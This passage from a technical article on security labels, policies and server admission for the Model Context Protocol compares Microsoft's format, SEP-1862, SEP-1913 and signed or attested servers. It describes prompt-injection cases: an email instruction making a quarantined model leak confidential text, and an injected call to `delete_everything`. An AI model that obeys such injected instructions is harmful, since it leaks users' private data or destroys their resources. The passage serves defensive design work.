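3. **Running the policy.** A policy engine receives the call's parameters, including the labels. The client can run its own engine or use the gateway's `eval_policy` tool. Microsoft has added two functions to Rego. One finds the label that applies to a given path, and the other calls read-only tools on the server, here to get the channel's members. The policy returns "allow", "deny" or "ask" with a message, and the default is "deny". Both members may read the summary, so the answer is "allow".
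4. **Making the call.** The client sends the call with its labels. The gateway passes it to the chat server, which needs no changes, and works out labels for the result from the labels of the arguments.
5. **Using the result.** The gateway returns the result with labels under the same key. The client attaches them to the value, ready for the next call.

The `$` label needs care in an interpreter. In Microsoft's clients, it holds the context label, and the channel policy skips the membership check if that label is trusted. In an interpreter, the planner writes the call from Alex's request alone, so a developer might reasonably set `$` to "trusted". An instruction in one email could then make the quarantined model copy confidential text from another email into the summary, and the policy would let the agent post the summary without checking who is in the channel. The call above avoids this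 because its `$` label also accounts for whether the arguments are trusted.

A client that doesn't know the format shows the tool to the model as usual, skips the policy, makes the call without labels and discards any labels on the result. The tool still works, and the user gets no warning that the data is unchecked. GitHub's server sends labels only to clients that ask for them, but it gives private files to other clients too.

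A client that does support the format may give a third-party server information it doesn't need, because the labels in step 2 reveal who may read the message. The company's own gateway can remove the labels before it forwards the call. A client that connects directly to the server could leave out the readers' names.

### A tool that reads public and private repositories

Compared with what an interpreter needs, the formats differ most in how finely they can label data:

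| Format | What a label can depend on | Readers | Parts of a result | Proof that the label is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hints | The tool | None | No | None |
| SEP-1862 | The tool and its arguments | None | No | None |
| SEP-1913 | The result | Levels and a private flag | Items in a list | None |
| Microsoft's format | The call and the result | Named people or "public" | Any field | None |

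These differences matter for GitHub's server, for example, because the same tools read both public and private repositories. Suppose Alex's company has a public repository, `docs`, and two private ones, `billing` and `payroll`, which have different members.

If the tool that reads files has one fixed label, that label has to be private, so the agent can't quote a file from `docs` in a public comment. If the label were public, the agent could also post files from `billing`.

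SEP-1862 would solve this if the resolved annotations included SEP-1913's `privateHint`. The client would send the repository's name, and the server would return whether that repository is private. However, the arguments to a search across all repositories don't identify which repositories the matches will come from. If the search returns one match from `docs` and one from `billing`, the interpreter needs a label on each match, which SEP-1913 could supply.

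A private flag can't show whether text from `billing` may be copied to `payroll`, since both repositories are private. That takes a list of readers, which would show that some members of `payroll` can't open `billing`. Microsoft's format can carry such a list, but this helps only if the server supplies one. GitHub's server currently puts one label on each whole result and distinguishes only public from private, so its labels would work for the file from `docs` but not for the search or the copy.

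Permissions have the same problem. SamMorrowDrums wanted GitHub's server to request access to private repositories only when a call needed it, but a tool's permissions don't depend on its arguments. A user who wants only public data still has to grant full repository access.

### Who could vouch for a label

All four formats rely on declarations from the server or a gateway in front of it. As gyorgy points out, a server that sends a false tool listing can just as easily send a false resolved annotation or sensitivity field, so someone else has to vouch for the server.

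*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that MCP should require labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. In its example, an agent moves a meeting because its user has a medical appointment, then names the treatment in an email to a colleague. A confidentiality label on the appointment's title would prevent this leak, which involves no attacker. A label could also have the value "unsure", which would make the client ask the user.

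Doshi and colleagues modelled this design in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. The checker quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data when there were no policies, but found none among the sequences it explored once policies were added. Harmless tasks still worked. The test supports the logic of the policies, but it assumes the labels are correct. Labels may be wrong even if the protocol requires them, because a hurried tool author may enter whatever value stops clients from blocking the tool.

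Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For outside tools, they suggest using only trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels before connecting a server.

A registry could certify a server's code once for all its users, but it would have to do so again whenever the code changed. It could certify only the code that assigns labels, not every label in advance, because the right label for a file depends on which repository the file comes from and who that repository's members are that day. For a remote server, the client would also need remote attestation to verify that the server is running the certified code.

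*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) specifies signed tool definitions and signed messages for MCP. If a signed message contained a label, the client could tell who had issued the label and whether anyone had altered it on the way, but not whether it was true.

An admission check happens earlier, when the client decides whether to use a server at all. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, the server publishes a small signed file that declares its clearance, the most sensitive level of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the client checks that:

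- it already knows the signing key, and the key hasn't expired;
- the key's owner has authority to vouch for that level;
- the signature matches the file;
- the clearance is at least as high as the data requires;
- the server's address is on the file's list, if it has one.

The default levels start with public (0), internal (1) and confidential (2). If Alex's sales report is confidential and a server is cleared only for internal data, the client refuses the connection because 1 is less than 2. Even if the client admits a server, the agent can use only the tools that the company has listed for that server.

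The system is in use, including with Google's Gmail server. Google publishes no clearance file, so the company that deploys the agent vouches for the server by registering it and listing the permitted tools. If an injected instruction leads the agent to call a tool that isn't on the list, such as `delete_everything`, the client blocks the call before contacting Google.

An interpreter can use a clearance to determine whether a server's operator may read the data in a call. The clearance doesn't provide labels for the results or stop an admitted server from misusing the tools it is allowed to offer. Withdrawing a clearance early is still future work.

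Policies raise a conflict of interest that labels don't. Under Microsoft's format, a server can supply the rule that determines whether a client may send it data, and a hostile server could supply one that always returns "allow". Even a rule that looks honest may rely on the same server to report who belongs to a channel. A client can safely use a server's policy only in addition to its own, applying whichever result is stricter. Microsoft's gateway avoids the conflict because the company writes or chooses the policies.

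### Standard fields, private metadata and hard controls

The blog post on annotations recommends `_meta` when one organisation runs both the server and the client, and as a way to try out an idea before proposing it. Keys in `_meta` normally begin with a domain name, so two companies' keys won't collide. But each company can invent its own format, and a client has to support every format it receives. An ordinary client reads none of them, which is the main argument for standard fields.

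Maintainers also have reasons to keep the standard small. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while companies want more annotations. A new field that most servers leave empor fill in incorrectly would add work for both groups. Sandboxes and network rules protect against malicious servers better than any field does, because they work regardless of what the server declares.

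Those controls can't replace labels, however, because they don't track where data came from. In the GitHub incident, every call went to a service the agent was allowed to use, so a firewall would not have blocked any of them.

Private metadata can become part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) after developers have used it. Some MCP libraries were already using `_meta` to carry identifiers that trace a request across systems when a proposal, now final, made this a convention of the protocol. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for labels and policies. That work could draw on the two existing implementations of Microsoft's format, in GitHub's server and in the gateway.

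An official extension would be a compromise. Extensions are optional, but a client that supports one declares this in its requests. Under a draft extension for file transfers, described on the Model Context Protocol blog in November 2026, a server should leave out tools that need the extension, or offer an alternative, if the client doesn't declare support. A label extension could work the same way. GitHub's server, for instance, could offer tools that read private repositories only to clients that declare support for labels. A client could still declare support and fail to enforce anything, but an old client that ignores labels would no longer receive private data through those tools.
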